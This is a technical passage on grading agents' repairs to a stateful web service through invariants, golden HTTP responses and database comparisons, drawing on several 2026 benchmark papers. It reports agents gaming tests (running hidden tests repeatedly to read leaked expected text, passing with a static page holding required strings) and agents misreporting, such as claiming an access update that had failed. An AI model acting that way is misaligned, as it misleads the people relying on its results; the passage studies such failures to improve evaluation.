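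### When to run the checks

The queries should run after each request, not just once at the end, because a later request can hide an earlier violation. Take W again, with A cancelled twice and B open, so that the stock is 18 instead of 15. If the client now cancels B, W computes 18 + 5 = 23 and caps it at 20. No open orders are left, so the sum is 20 and the invariant holds. A test that cancelled every order before running the query would therefore pass W.

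Running the query after each request avoids this and shows which request caused the violation. But if the service updates the stock through a background queue, the data may be briefly inconsistent after the reply. Unless the task statement rules out such a delay, the grader should wait for the queue to empty, or repeat the query for a limited time before reporting a violation.

Simultaneous requests can reveal faults that no sequence of single requests would. Suppose two cancellations of A arrive together at a service with fix R1. Both requests may read the status while it is still open, both pass R1's check, and both add 3 to the stock. R1 is safe only if it locks the order while it works, or if it changes the status with a conditional update and returns the units only when that update changed a row:

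```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE id = :order_id AND status <> 'cancelled';
```

Whether the grader may test this depends on the task statement. "A second cancellation must change nothing" arguably covers a repeat that arrives before the first has finished, and phones that retry before getting a response do send such repeats. But some careful developers would read it as describing one cancellation after another, so the author should add a sentence about simultaneous requests before including them in the test. Sion and April's example verification report acknowledges the same gap in a payment service, listing concurrent retries across several copies of the service as not verified because the test environment doesn't model them.

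Invariants suit tests of concurrent work particularly well. The usual standard for such work is serializability, which *Tracking State Footprints* describes as tasks appearing to execute atomically, so that the result matches that of running them one at a time in some order. The grader often cannot know which order that was, and different orders can lead to different correct results. If two customers compete for the last pair of shoes, either may get it. An invariant holds after every correct order, so the grader can check it without knowing which one occurred.

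A single concurrent test proves little, because the requests may not collide. If the fault appears in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability that n attempts all miss it is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 36% for 20 attempts and 5% for 60. The grader should also read all the figures in one SQL statement, as the query above does. If it reads the stock and the orders in separate statements, another cancellation could take effect between them and cause the grader to report a violation that never existed.

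### When a correct fix changes the tables

All these queries work only if the tables keep their names and meanings. An agent might sensibly remove the `stock` column and calculate the free stock from the deliveries and open orders. Double cancellation would then be harmless, since there would be no stored number to increase twice. But the query would fail with a missing-column error, and a carelessly written grader would mark the fix wrong.

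*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with programs that inspect 33 desktop applications. Some of these programs read the applications' own SQLite databases, and faults such as "brittle assumptions about application schemas" can survive ordinary testing. To find such faults, the researchers had a strong agent carry out about 15 fairly easy tasks per application. They then compared the program's verdict on each criterion with a language model's and repaired the program where it was at fault.

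A task author can avoid the assumption by reading the data through the public interface, for example by requesting the product over HTTP and taking the stock from the reply. For two of their services, Sion and April screened the hidden tests mechanically for access to internal state. However, the agent may have changed the interface, so a fix could report a stock of 15 while the database contains 18. Alternatively, the task statement can require `products` and `orders` to keep their columns and meanings. That makes direct queries fair, but it also forbids some good designs. For the order service, this restriction would be reasonable only if other programs also read the tables.

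A query that cannot run should not count as a violation. Gao's checks return "unknown" when the available facts establish neither success nor failure, and a missing column is a good reason to return it. A person can then review the fix. Wang and colleagues give such cases to a language model, which makes the final decision using the results of the coded checks and the agent's actions. They argue that rigid code misjudges too many runs in imperfect simulated services. Wei and colleagues found that coded checks agreed with human judges more closely than a language model did, especially where success depended on small details of the stored state. The two findings are compatible, since Wang's model also receives the coded results. For a sum that must equal 20, though, a language model adds little once the query has run.

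### Invariants inferred from recorded runs

Writing invariants by hand takes thought, and tools can propose some of them. The best known is Daikon, described in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007). Daikon records the values of variables while a program runs and tests a fixed set of possible properties against them, such as that a variable is constant, that it lies within a range, or that two variables have a linear relationship. It discards every property that a recorded value contradicts and reports those that survive and are unlikely to be coincidences. These invariants are only "likely" because they are not guaranteed to hold in executions that nobody recorded, as *Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants* (Nimmer and Ernst, 2001) points out.

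*AGORA* (Alonso, Segura and Ruiz-Cortés, 2023) extended Daikon to REST APIs, the common style of interface for services reached over HTTP. The tool reads the API's formal description and a set of requests and replies, and it can detect up to 105 types of invariant in the replies. On 11 operations from 7 commercial APIs, its precision was 81.2%, so nearly one in five of the invariants it reported was wrong. Checks built from the correct invariants detected about six in ten of the errors that the researchers had planted in the replies, and they revealed 11 real bugs in services such as GitHub and YouTube. Its successor, *AGORA+* (2025), had a precision of 80% on 25 operations from 20 APIs and detected 48% of planted errors.

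That precision is good enough for a developer who reads each suggestion, but too low for a grader that requires every check to pass. If ten inferred invariants each had an independent 81.2% chance of being correct, all ten would be correct only about one time in eight.

The order service shows where the wrong invariants come from. Suppose the author records R1 while clients place orders A and B and then cancel A twice. The stock and the open quantity go through the pairs (20, 0), (17, 3), (12, 8) and (15, 5). The tool could report, correctly for this run, that `received` is always 20, that every order is for 3 to 5 units, and that the stock equals 20 minus the open quantity. The first two hold only because of the seeded data. The third is the conservation rule with this product's 20 units in place of `received`, so it would reject a correct service if the test included a product with 50 units.

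Recording the faulty service would be worse. The second cancellation adds the pair (18, 5), which contradicts the conservation rule, so the tool discards that rule. It keeps the weaker rule that the stock never exceeds `received`, because 18 is less than 20. The resulting check would accept both the original fault and W. Recordings for a repair task should therefore come from a reference fix.

More varied recordings remove many of the accidental invariants. A second product with a different number of units eliminates the constant 20, and an order for 40 units eliminates the limit of 5. *SATORI* (2025) calls the need for sufficiently diverse requests the main limitation of AGORA+ and derives checks from the API's written description instead. *MASTOR* (2026) derives them from the source code, which also covers conditions that no recorded request has triggered. In a repair task, that code would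 again have to be the reference fix, because a rule derived from the faulty cancellation code would include the fault.

Varied recordings cannot rule out every accidental invariant, because some come from choices specific to the reference fix. If R1 always answers a repeated cancellation with 409, every recording of R1 will fit a rule that requires 409. The author has to check each surviving candidate against the list of justified requirements and discard any that the agent's material doesn't support.

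## Recording and comparing golden HTTP responses

A service can satisfy the conservation rule and still answer a request for order A with the details of order B. An invariant constrains the stored data but doesn't specify what a particular request should return. Comparing the service's replies with golden responses checks for this kind of error.

### From preserving behaviour to repairing it

The technique comes from maintaining old, undocumented code. Before changing such code, developers often record what it does now so that they notice unintended changes. They call the recording a golden master and the tests built on it characterization tests. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026), which describes a tool that captures an existing web application so that an agent can rebuild it, traces the idea to Michael Feathers's 2004 book on legacy code. Snapshot tests automate the process. The test framework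 stores an output on the first run and reports any difference on later runs, and the developer then either fixes the code or approves the new output. Tools such as VCR and WireMock record real HTTP requests and responses for later replay.

All of these methods treat current behaviour as correct, so a repair task can't use them unchanged. A recording of the faulty order service would show a stock of 18 after the second cancellation, and the grader would accept W and reject R1 and R2. For the behaviour under repair, the task author has to record the reply from a reference fix or write the expected reply by hand from the contract, meaning the task statement and any API documentation the agent can read.

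Recording the faulty service is still useful for comparison. The author can send the same requests to it and to the reference fix, and compare the replies. Each difference should follow from the contract. For the order service with R1 as the reference, there are two differences: the reply to the second cancellation changes from 200 to 409, and the stock afterwards changes from 18 to 15. The task statement accounts for the stock change but not for the 409.

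### Making the recording

The grader loads the same rows into a fresh database before every test so that each recording starts from a known state. Otherwise a response may depend on data left by an earlier test.

A grader that runs the service in a container can often set the clock. Starting it at the same time for each run and letting it advance is usually better than freezing it. With a frozen clock, sessions never expire, and two orders placed one after the other get the same timestamp, so a list sorted by time has no definite order.

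Fixing the random seed helps the author get a stable recording of the reference fix, but it doesn't justify requiring another fix to produce the same random values. Two correct fixes may draw random numbers in a different order and so generate different receipt codes from the same seed.

When a service under test calls another service, such as a payment provider, the test needs a stand-in that returns recorded replies. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, a method for testing agents that businesses deploy, Song (2026) warns against returning these replies in the order they were recorded. If a new version makes two harmless reads in the opposite order, each read gets the other's reply, and the test fails for a reason unrelated to correctness. Song's stand-ins instead choose a reply based on the call's arguments and the session's simulated state. Song does not compare the two methods experimentally,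 but the problem follows from how replay in recorded order works.

A fix may also make a call that the reference never made, such as checking with the payment provider whether a refund already exists before sending one. No recorded reply covers that call, and Song treats recorded observations as invalid once a candidate leaves the recorded path. The task author then needs a simulated provider that keeps its own state.

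The recording should be a sequence of requests, since few faults in a stateful service appear in a single one. The grader also has to carry identifiers forward. If the reference fix happened to give order A the number 41, a stored request to `/orders/41/cancel` would work only on services that assign the same number. The grader should read the identifier from the first reply and insert it into later requests:

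```python
# the database starts with 20 units of product 1 and no orders
a = post("/orders", {"product_id": 1, "qty": 3}).json()["id"]
b = post("/orders", {"product_id": 1, "qty": 5}).json()["id"]
assert get("/products/1").json()["stock"] == 12

post(f"/orders/{a}/cancel")
assert get("/products/1").json()["stock"] == 15

repeat = post(f"/orders/{a}/cancel")
assert repeat.status_code < 500
assert get("/products/1").json()["stock"] == 15
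```

It helps to record the reference fix's responses twice, each time from fresh data. Any value that differs between the two recordings is unsuitable for an exact comparison. A matching value can be unsuitable too, as with R1, which returns 409 every time even though the task statement doesn't specify that status code.

### Choosing a comparison for each field

The grader should parse JSON replies before comparing them, because spacing and the order of the keys carry no meaning. It can then treat each field separately. Suppose the reply to a new order also includes a creation time and a random receipt code:

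| Field | Recorded value | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| `product_id`, `qty`, `status` | 1, 3, `open` | exact value |
| `created_at` | the time of recording | type: any valid timestamp |
| `receipt_code` | a random string | presence: any value that isn't empty |
| `id` | 41 | relation: the same in every later reply about this order, and different from B's |

For the middle two rows, the grader can mask the value by replacing it with a placeholder in both replies before comparing them. Each identifier needs its own placeholder, because if they all become `<id>`, a reply about order B can match a recording about order A. Replacing order A's number with `<order A>` wherever it appears lets the grader detect the mix-up.

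Deciding what to mask is error-prone. Fawcett's tool uses text patterns to decide which parts of a page are fixed. It misclassified a fixed grading scale as changing data and a live count of "2,007" as fixed text. The second mistake made a page's test pass on some runs and fail on others with no change to the code. Running the tests against the original application exposed both mistakes. Masking too much is harder to notice because the test keeps passing. In another application, the tool classified fixed menu prices as changing data, so the test would have accepted any valid price, although the prices in the rebuilt application happened to be correct.

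When the documentation doesn't specify an order for a list, the grader must not enforce one. It can instead sort both lists by the same field and compare them item by item, which ignores the original order but still catches duplicates. Comparing the lists as sets is common, but it misses duplicates. If a faulty fix returns orders A, B and B instead of A and B, both lists become the set {A, B}. If the documentation specifies that the newest order comes first, the grader should check that.

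Correct fixes may also add fields, such as a `cancelled_at` time. Unless the contract forbids extra fields, the grader should ignore any that aren't in the recording. It should still flag missing fields, because existing clients may depend on them.

Checking only that a response contains certain strings is a very weak test. In one of Fawcett's trials, the page test for a to-do application required only that three fixed strings appear. The original page let users create, change and delete entries, but the agent passed the test with a static page that contained the strings and had no working features.

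### The second cancellation

Assume the faulty service and W both answer a repeated cancellation with 200 and the cancelled order, as R2 does. The next table compares a check based on R1's reply to the second cancellation with one based on the stock a client reads afterwards.

| Version | Reply to the repeat | Stock read afterwards | Reply must match R1's | Stock must be 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
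| Faulty service | 200 | 18 | fails | fails |
| R1 | 409 | 15 | passes | passes |
| R2 | 200 | 15 | fails | passes |
| W | 200 | 18 | fails | fails |

The exact match rejects R2, even though R2 is correct. It also rejects the two wrong versions, but only by luck. If the author had recorded R2 instead, the same comparison would accept the faulty service and W and reject R1. The reply contains the order's status but no information about the stock, so no comparison of that reply alone can detect the fault.

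Replies to requests that change data often have this weakness. A service can return an order marked as cancelled without having stored the cancellation. After each such request, the grader should read everything the request could have affected, which here means order A, order B and the product.

The grader can still check the reply to the second cancellation for server errors, and the code above does so by rejecting status codes of 500 and over. A service that crashes on that request would leave the stock at 15, but hardly any developer would call the repair finished.

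### Comparing status codes by category

The first digit of an HTTP status code gives its category. Codes from 200 to 299 indicate success, 400 to 499 a problem with the request, and 500 to 599 a problem in the server. Comparing only the category is a compromise between matching the exact code and ignoring it.

von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, use this rule in a system that generates web services for agents to build, together with functional tests and security attacks. Agents may build each service in any of 14 frameworks, and frameworks differ in their defaults. Given a request with a missing field, some return 400 and others return 422. A test that looks only at the category accepts either, so a developer doesn't fail for keeping the framework's default.

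von Arx and colleagues also tested how much the framework of the reference solutions influenced the tests. They generated the tests three times, with references in Python, JavaScript and Go, and ran all three sets on the same solutions. The ranking of the models stayed stable, but pass rates moved. Gemini 3 Pro passed 74% with the tests from the Python references and 82% with each of the other two sets. Some of that difference may come from the language model writing new tests each time, rather than from the framework. Either way, loosening the status codes didn't remove every trace of how the author had made the tests.

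Comparing status categories doesn't help R2, because 409 and 200 are in different categories. It can also be too loose. In Veit's work-management task, it would accept the 403 that reveals another company's project as well as the required 404. The grader should require an exact code if the contract specifies one. If the contract requires only that the service refuse, checking the category is enough, preferably with a follow-up read to confirm that the refused request changed nothing.

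The same loosening can apply to a response's content. One generated service in *AUTOBAXBUILDER* draws badges as SVG, a text format in which the order of an element's attributes doesn't matter. The first test required an exact text match, but correct implementations wrote the attributes in different orders, so the system replaced the match with a check of the image's properties.

### Faulty recordings

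An expected reply can be wrong even if it wasn't recorded from a faulty system. von Arx and colleagues compared their generated tests with the expert-written tests in BaxBench, the benchmark their system extends. The two sets gave the same verdict on 80.9% of solutions. The researchers investigated the tasks with the most disagreement and found errors in the experts' tests.

One task has the service combine images into an animation with a given duration for each frame. The test measured the duration with a library that returns milliseconds but treated the value as seconds, so it rejected nearly all services and passed a few that had set the wrong duration. The task also has an option to append the frames in reverse. Some services repeated the last frame at the turning point and others didn't, but the test accepted only one frame count. The researchers changed it to accept both counts.

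In another task, the mistake was in the request, which sent emails with extra line breaks that violate the email format. Services that followed the standard rejected them. Such errors are easy to miss if the reference accepts the malformed emails, because the recording then looks normal.

Timing can also spoil a recording. Fawcett built a small application with an animated counter that climbs from 0 to 12,400, and had the tool capture it. The captured page text contained "0", while the screenshot from the same run showed "104+". An agent given this capture as its specification hard-coded "104+" into its page. Fawcett then made the tool wait for animations to settle, and the next agent hard-coded "12,400", which is the correct final number, but left out the animation. When Fawcett slowed the counter to ten seconds, the tool captured 8,029.

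This is only one application, which the tool's author built to test animation, and it was rebuilt once before the change and once after. In October 2026 Fawcett froze the report and corrected or withdrew several of its claims, but none about the counter.

HTTP replies can have the same problem when a service continues working after it has answered. An order may be `processing` at first and `confirmed` a second later, so a golden response recorded too early contains `processing`. Fawcett's agents could see the faulty capture and copied it. An agent in a graded task can't see the golden response, so the grader would instead reject correct services that finished sooner. One remedy is to repeat the read until the value stops changing, which Fawcett proposes for page text but didn't build. The task author would do this while recording, and the grader while comparing.

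### Writing the expected replies first

A recording also reproduces any fault in the reference fix. In *BACKENDFORGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead wrote the expected behaviour from the contract and corrected the reference service whenever it behaved differently.

The benchmark has 56 tasks adapted from open-source applications such as web shops, chat servers and booking systems. The agent gets a written specification and an OpenAPI file, a machine-readable description of the service's requests and replies, and builds the whole service in Python. The grader starts the finished service and judges it only by its HTTP replies, a method that would also work for repair tasks. In five tasks, the grader also simulates an outside service for calendars, deliveries or payments.

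Language-model agents did most of the construction. A test agent wrote tests from the two documents, and a review agent rejected those based on guesses about undocumented behaviour, leaving 7,250 base tests. A code agent built the reference services only after this, so the base tests could not depend on how a reference happened to work.

The next stage searched for behaviour that the base tests had missed. The test agent proposed a new test, ran it on the current reference, and discarded it if the reference passed. If the reference failed, the review agent accepted the test only if the contract stated or necessarily implied its central requirement. For each accepted test, the code agent repaired the reference, without changing the contract or the test, until it passed the new test and all earlier ones.

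The researchers illustrate the rule with a request to delete something that doesn't exist. A service may return 404, or it may return 204, a success code for a reply without content, because the item is absent either way. If the contract doesn't specify which, a test that requires one particular code adds a hidden requirement, as the 409 does in the order service. The review agent's instructions also exclude unspecified ordering, default page sizes and unstated effects on related records. The agent rejected 113 candidates, most often because they were based on an over-interpretation of the task, made an unsupported assertion, or involved a gap in the written contract.

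The process added 640 tests, about 11 per service. Each one had exposed a fault in a reference that passed every earlier test. Golden responses recorded from those references could have included the same faults as correct replies. Any fix to a reference therefore also needs to be checked against the contract.

The larger test set changed the results considerably. A model succeeds on a task only if its service passes all the tests for that task:

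| Model | Base tests | After one round of additions | After two rounds | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.4% | 42.9% | 37.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 37.5% | 28.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.3% | 8.9% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.1% | 12.5% | 7.1% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.5 fell from 31 tasks to 16 and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 33 to 10, which reversed their ranking. The number of tests had grown by only 8.8%.

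The added tests concentrated on areas with few base tests. More than a third of the base tests covered the API surface (the basic set of requests and replies), but none of the added tests did. Tests of stored state made up 2.4% of the base tests and 19.7% of the added ones, while tests of authorization (who may see or change what) made up 14.4% and 29.8%. A grader that checks individual replies and rarely reads the data back will probably have similar gaps.

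Part of the fall comes from how Guo and colleagues count success. The average service has 141 tests, and a service with an independent 99.5% chance of passing each one would pass them all only about half the time. The selection also favours tests that language models find difficult, because a test was included only if a reference written by a language model had failed it.

It's harder to know whether all 640 tests are fair. The review agent was a language model, and a repaired reference that passes every test shows only that one service can satisfy them all. R1 would pass a test that demanded 409, but the test would still be unfair. Some correct services may have failed, though requiring the contract to support each test makes this less likely than with unreviewed tests.

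### What an agent can learn from repeated grading

Guo and colleagues also let one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, run the hidden tests while it worked. The model saw only whether each run passed or failed and, for a failure, the stage where it occurred, such as building the service, starting it or running the tests. It did not see any requests, expected replies or test names. With this feedback, the model completed 7 of the 56 tasks, including the only 2 it had completed without it.

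The other 49 tasks still failed. In one, the agent failed the test stage a ninth time, concluded that it had tried everything it could think of, and submitted the service with attempts left. An agent that sees only "fail" knows to keep looking but not where. The improvement from 2 to 7 is small in absolute terms and comes from one model, but it means scores with and without such feedback aren't comparable.

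Detailed feedback can reveal the golden response. In one of Fawcett's experiments, a hidden test required the exact text of a page, which the agents' specification didn't contain. The agents could run the test, and its failure message printed the missing text. In seven of the nine valid runs, the agents ran the hidden tests at least five times, and all seven runs passed. In the other two, the agents ran them once, as instructed, and failed because their pages contained placeholder text.

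The failure message leaked the golden text, and the requirement was also unfair because agents that obeyed the instructions could not have worked out that text from anything they were given. Fawcett added the page's fixed text to the specification, and all eight valid runs in the next batch passed. This made the requirement fair, but the leak remained because the agents could still run the hidden tests repeatedly. To prevent such leaks, a grader should keep its expected replies out of any output that the agent can see.

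### When no golden response exists

For some requests, nobody can specify the correct reply in advance. A shop's search may rank its results in many sensible ways, or the grader may run on a copy of a live database whose contents the task author doesn't know. The author can instead use a metamorphic relation, a condition on the replies one system gives to two or more related requests.

A metamorphic relation is a condition that must hold between the reply to a request and the reply to a changed version of that request, whatever the two replies are. For example, if the first request searches for shoes and the second adds a maximum price, every product in the second reply should also be in the first. Checking this requires no list of the correct shoes. Similarly, joining all the pages of an order list should give the same orders as one request for the complete list, provided that no order changes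 in the meantime.

The repetition check for invariants has the same form. In the order service, the grader can apply it to replies by reading the stock just before and after the second cancellation and checking that the two numbers are equal. The check doesn't need the recorded 15, so it works for any starting stock.

The badge service in *AUTOBAXBUILDER* has a simpler relation, since it is specified to always produce the same badge for the same input. An early test therefore sent one input repeatedly and compared the images. The order in which the service writes the attributes doesn't affect the test result, as long as it stays the same across responses.

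A metamorphic relation needs support in the contract like any other requirement. The rule about shoes would be unfair to a shop that deliberately suggests similar products when a price limit leaves too few results. The pagination rule would also be unfair if the documentation said that the complete list leaves out archived orders.

These relations also miss faults that affect both replies in the same way. If a fix stops the first cancellation from returning units to stock, the stock is 12 before and after the second cancellation, so the readings match and the check passes. A service that reports a stock of 0 for every product also passes. If the author can work out even one correct value, such as 15 after the first cancellation, the grader should check it alongside the relation.

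## Comparing the final database with an expected one

A service's replies show only part of what it stores. Suppose a fix cancels order A correctly but also cancels the same customer's order for another product and returns those units to stock. Replies about A, B and the first product all look right, and the conservation rule holds for both products. A grader that checks replies would catch the error only if its author had thought to query the other order, while comparing the whole database with a golden state would catch it either way.

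When the agent operates the system, for instance by handling a customer's cancellation, its actions change the data. In a repair task the agent changes code, so the grader sends a fixed series of requests to the repaired service before comparing the databases. The task author can produce the golden state by running the reference actions or the reference fix on a fresh copy of the same data.

### τ-bench, AppWorld and their successors

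τ-bench (2024) made this method popular for agents. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent talks to the customer and calls tools that read and write a database. It also has to follow a written company policy. The original release has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the grading as a comparison of the final database with a target state, with success only if they match. Some tasks also require the agent's replies to contain a particular text.

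*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* praises this comparison for giving "unambiguous success criteria". The comparison is unambiguous, but the expected state may not be the only correct one.

AppWorld (2024), a simulated world of apps and people, runs its tests on the difference between the data before and after the agent's work. According to *One Success Isn't Reliability*, AppWorld's tests accept alternative solutions while detecting side effects.

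Later versions have replaced the original τ-bench, but comparing final databases is still common practice. τ²-bench (2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer can also use tools. According to the blog post *Tau-Bench*, that domain uses assertion functions written for each task to check whether the final state meets goal conditions, instead of comparing it with a stored copy of the database. In March 2026 the maintainers released τ³-bench with corrected tasks, and they now mark the original repository as outdated. Scores on the 2024 tasks are therefore not directly comparable with scores on the corrected ones.

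### The method step by step

1. Load the seeded data into a fresh database and start the system.
2. Take a snapshot, a copy of every table, including those the task should not affect.
3. Let the agent work, or send the test requests to the repaired service, and wait for any background work to finish.
4. Take a second snapshot.
5. List every inserted row, every deleted row and every field whose value changed.
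6. Compare this list with the changes that the task requires and the further changes that it permits. Fail the run if a required change is missing or if any other change appears.

Let Δ be the set of observed changes, R the required changes and P the permitted ones. The run passes if

R ⊆ Δ ⊆ R ∪ P.

The left half detects missing work and the right half detects side effects. Whole-state equality, in which the final database must match the golden state exactly, is the special case where P is empty.

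A short function can compute the difference:

```python
# a snapshot maps (table, primary key) to a row, for example
# {("orders", "A"): {"product_id": 1, "qty": 3, "status": "open"}}
def diff(before, after):
    changes = set()
    for key in before.keys() | after.keys():
        if key not in after:
            changes.add((key, "row deleted"))
        elif key not in before:
            changes.add((key, "row inserted"))
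        else:
            old, new = before[key], after[key]
            for field in old.keys() | new.keys():
                if old.get(field) != new.get(field):
                    changes.add((key, field, old.get(field), new.get(field)))
    return changes
```

Inserted rows are harder to compare because the database usually generates their keys. An agent that makes one failed attempt before creating a support ticket may end up with ticket 8 where the golden state has ticket 7. The grader should match new rows by meaningful fields, such as the customer and the type of request, and check that the number of matches is correct. It can't require an exact match on a ticket's free-text description, because two agents rarely write the same sentence.

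In a repair task, the fix may change the tables when the service starts. The task author can take the first snapshot after startup, so that a new, empty column doesn't count as a side effect. A separate comparison with the seeded data shows whether startup altered any existing values.

As with recorded replies, an attempt must not start with anything left over from an earlier one. *One Success Isn't Reliability* gives each attempt its own session and doesn't let attempts share database rows or cached tool state.

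### A fix that records the cancellation time

Suppose the order service's seeded data contain a second product, with 10 units received and 8 in stock, and an open order C for 2 units of that product. Orders A and B are open as before, and the first product has 12 units in stock. The grader cancels A twice. The author makes the golden state with R1.

A new correct fix, R3, checks the order's status as R1 does. It also adds a column `cancelled_at` to the `orders` table and records there when a client first cancels an order. The task statement neither requires nor forbids this, and many developers would consider it good practice. The faulty fix X, described above, also cancels the customer's other order, here C.

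The author's list of changes could look like this:

| Row and field | Change | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| order A, `status` | `open` to `cancelled` | required |
| product 1, `stock` | 12 to 15 | required |
| order A, any column that the fix added | empty to any value | permitted |
| everything else | any | forbidden |

The two methods then give these verdicts:

| Version | Changes after cancelling A twice | Whole-state equality | Permitted-changes list |
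|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R2 | A cancelled, stock of product 1 from 12 to 15 | passes | passes |
| R3 | the same, plus a time in A's `cancelled_at` | fails | passes |
| W | A cancelled, stock of product 1 from 12 to 18 | fails | fails |
| X | the same as R1, plus C cancelled and stock of product 2 from 8 to 10 | fails | fails |

Whole-state equality rejects R3 because R1's golden state has no cancellation time. A second golden state recorded from R3 wouldn't help, since the time differs on every run unless the grader controls the clock.

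Even if the comparison ignores times, the number of golden states grows quickly. If a correct fix may include or omit each of n harmless changes independently, there are 2ⁿ correct final states. For three such changes, the check needs either eight golden states or a list of three permitted changes.

A final comparison alone would also accept a variant of R3 that overwrites the time on the second cancellation, which breaks the rule that a second cancellation "must change nothing". The grader can detect this by taking another snapshot between the two cancellations. It then checks the first cancellation's changes against the list and requires the second to make none, except in any log tables the author has excluded.

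Whoever writes a permitted-changes list has to think of the harmless changes in advance. If R3 stored the cancellation time in a separate table, the list above would reject it. Overly broad permissions can let harmful changes through. If the list permitted any change to `orders`, the check would accept a fix that altered B's quantity. Each permission should therefore be as narrow as possible, specifying the row and the field.

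Checking only the required changes would avoid rejecting correct runs over harmless differences elsewhere in the database, but it would also pass an agent that completed the task and did unrelated damage. Zhu and colleagues found this weakness in OSWorld and WebArena, two benchmarks of computer and web use, whose state checks covered only the data relevant to the task.

In one task from *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a page shows three similar tables, and the agent has to filter the one with invoices. The check requires two filter settings on that table and no filters on the orders and payouts tables.

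### Thinkingbox and its single golden state

*One Success Isn't Reliability* introduces Thinkingbox, a test environment and benchmark from researchers at Microsoft and four universities. Its 507 tasks cover retail, hotels, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated user, consults a written policy, and changes records through tools. The databases have only 72 to 231 rows per domain, so comparing all of their content takes little compute.

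The grader first checks whether the final database differs from the golden state, then reports any differences field by field. As in *Davinci-Tool*, an agent passes only if it passes every yes-or-no check. Here the checks cover the final state, the side effects and, in 30 tasks, the agent's final message. In the other 477 tasks, an agent that makes the correct changes but tells the customer something false still passes. The researchers accept this to keep a language model's judgement out of most verdicts.

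To rule out alternative correct outcomes, their reviewers check each case individually and revise or drop it if essential information is unavailable or the policy supports conflicting outcomes. Every remaining task has a single golden state, which the agent may reach by any route.

This is reasonable for business tasks, where the author writes the policy and can write it so that every case has one correct outcome. But the benchmark then contains no requests that two competent employees might properly settle in different ways. The author of a repair task has less control over which outcomes are correct, because developers choose how to store data and the policy doesn't cover a column like `cancelled_at`.

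A single golden state can also be more precise than the task requires. In one retail case, the customer asks about the status of a ticket for a missing package. The policy requires the agent to put the ticket on hold, and the golden state sets the update time to 13:00:10. In another case, the agent creates a ticket at 13:00:05 and closes it at 13:00:10, so the simulated clock apparently advances during the run. If the grader checks the exact second, which is unclear, a correct agent that made one more call before the update could fail on the time alone.

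The reviewers also looked for ambiguous requests and fragile checks by reading full records of agents' attempts. They revised a task only when a record showed a defect in the task, and they did not treat a model's failure as evidence of a defect.

### What the comparison finds

Each model attempted every Thinkingbox task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its attempts, the best result. It passed 241 of the 507 tasks (47.5%) on every attempt, and about 36% of its attempts on the other 266. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have passed only about 0.03% of tasks all 20 times. A single attempt per task would have given nearly the same average, but would not have shown that the model was dependable on less than half of the benchmark.

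The comparison also exposed failures that looked like successes. Li, Ko and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed some data, its last tool call had returned no explicit error, and it had ended the conversation normally. A grader that relied on these signs would have accepted that 67%.

In one case, an employee asked for an upgrade from read-only to write access. The agent tried to grant it but got an error because the employee already had access to the application. The agent still told the employee that it had updated the access. The final database had 12 access records instead of the expected 13, and five support tickets instead of six. The correct procedure was to revoke the read-only access, grant write access and record the change in a ticket.

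About 78% of the failed attempts left a wrong value in some field, 25% lacked an expected change, and 43% had an extra one. An attempt could count in several categories. Checking only for the required result would miss the extra changes. The 43% figure doesn't measure how much harm they did, though, because a comparison with a single golden state treats a duplicate refund and a harmless extra note the same.

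*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) applies the permitted-changes approach to agents that operate old Windows software through its screens. Each of its 28 tasks has a contract that records the starting state, the goal, and the allowed and forbidden changes. When a task involves changing patient records in a dental practice program, the grader compares database snapshots from before and after the run and accepts only the intended changes to rows or fields. Database differences are the main check in four tasks. Most of the others check files, windows or returned values. Checking that an exported PDF exists, for example, shows less about its content than a database comparison shows about a patient record.

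In one run, an agent had to add a patient. It reported success and returned a plausible record, but the database contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. Inspecting the agent's report or counting the new rows would have missed this.

Reintjes and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of failure. A valid failure leaves the monitored data in an acceptable state, so someone can try again, whereas an invalid failure leaves unwanted changes that someone has to repair. They divide successes in the same way and call a run atomic if it ends in a valid success or a valid failure.

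| Agent, with expert-written instructions | Valid success | Valid failure | Invalid success or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 21.4% | 35.7% |

GPT-5.4 was atomic in every run but completed only one of the 28 tasks. An agent that did nothing would be just as atomic, so this measure is meaningful only alongside the rate of valid successes. Each percentage comes from one run per task, and Reintjes and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the models.

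### When the right result is no change

The same problem affects golden states. Suppose an airline customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, apply the policy and refuse. None of this changes the database, so the golden state is identical to the starting state, and an agent that does nothing also matches it.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on τ-bench with an agent that returned immediately without doing anything. It passed 6.0% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% of airline tasks that an agent based on GPT-4o had passed. The golden states were correct, because the tasks it passed required leaving the data unchanged, but the comparison could not distinguish an agent that decided to refuse from one that did no work.

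Requiring some text in the agent's replies helps only if the text is hard to produce by accident. In a few tasks the required text was as short as "4". Zhu and colleagues therefore tried a second agent that output all the data, and it passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has three items on comparing states. The golden states should include every state that a successful agent could reach. The comparison should cover data unrelated to the task as well as related data. The expected state should be complex enough that a trivial change is unlikely to match it. In the checklist paper's assessment, τ-bench met the first two items and failed the third. The checklist also asks benchmarks to publish the scores of trivial agents, which nine of the ten benchmarks assessed had not done.

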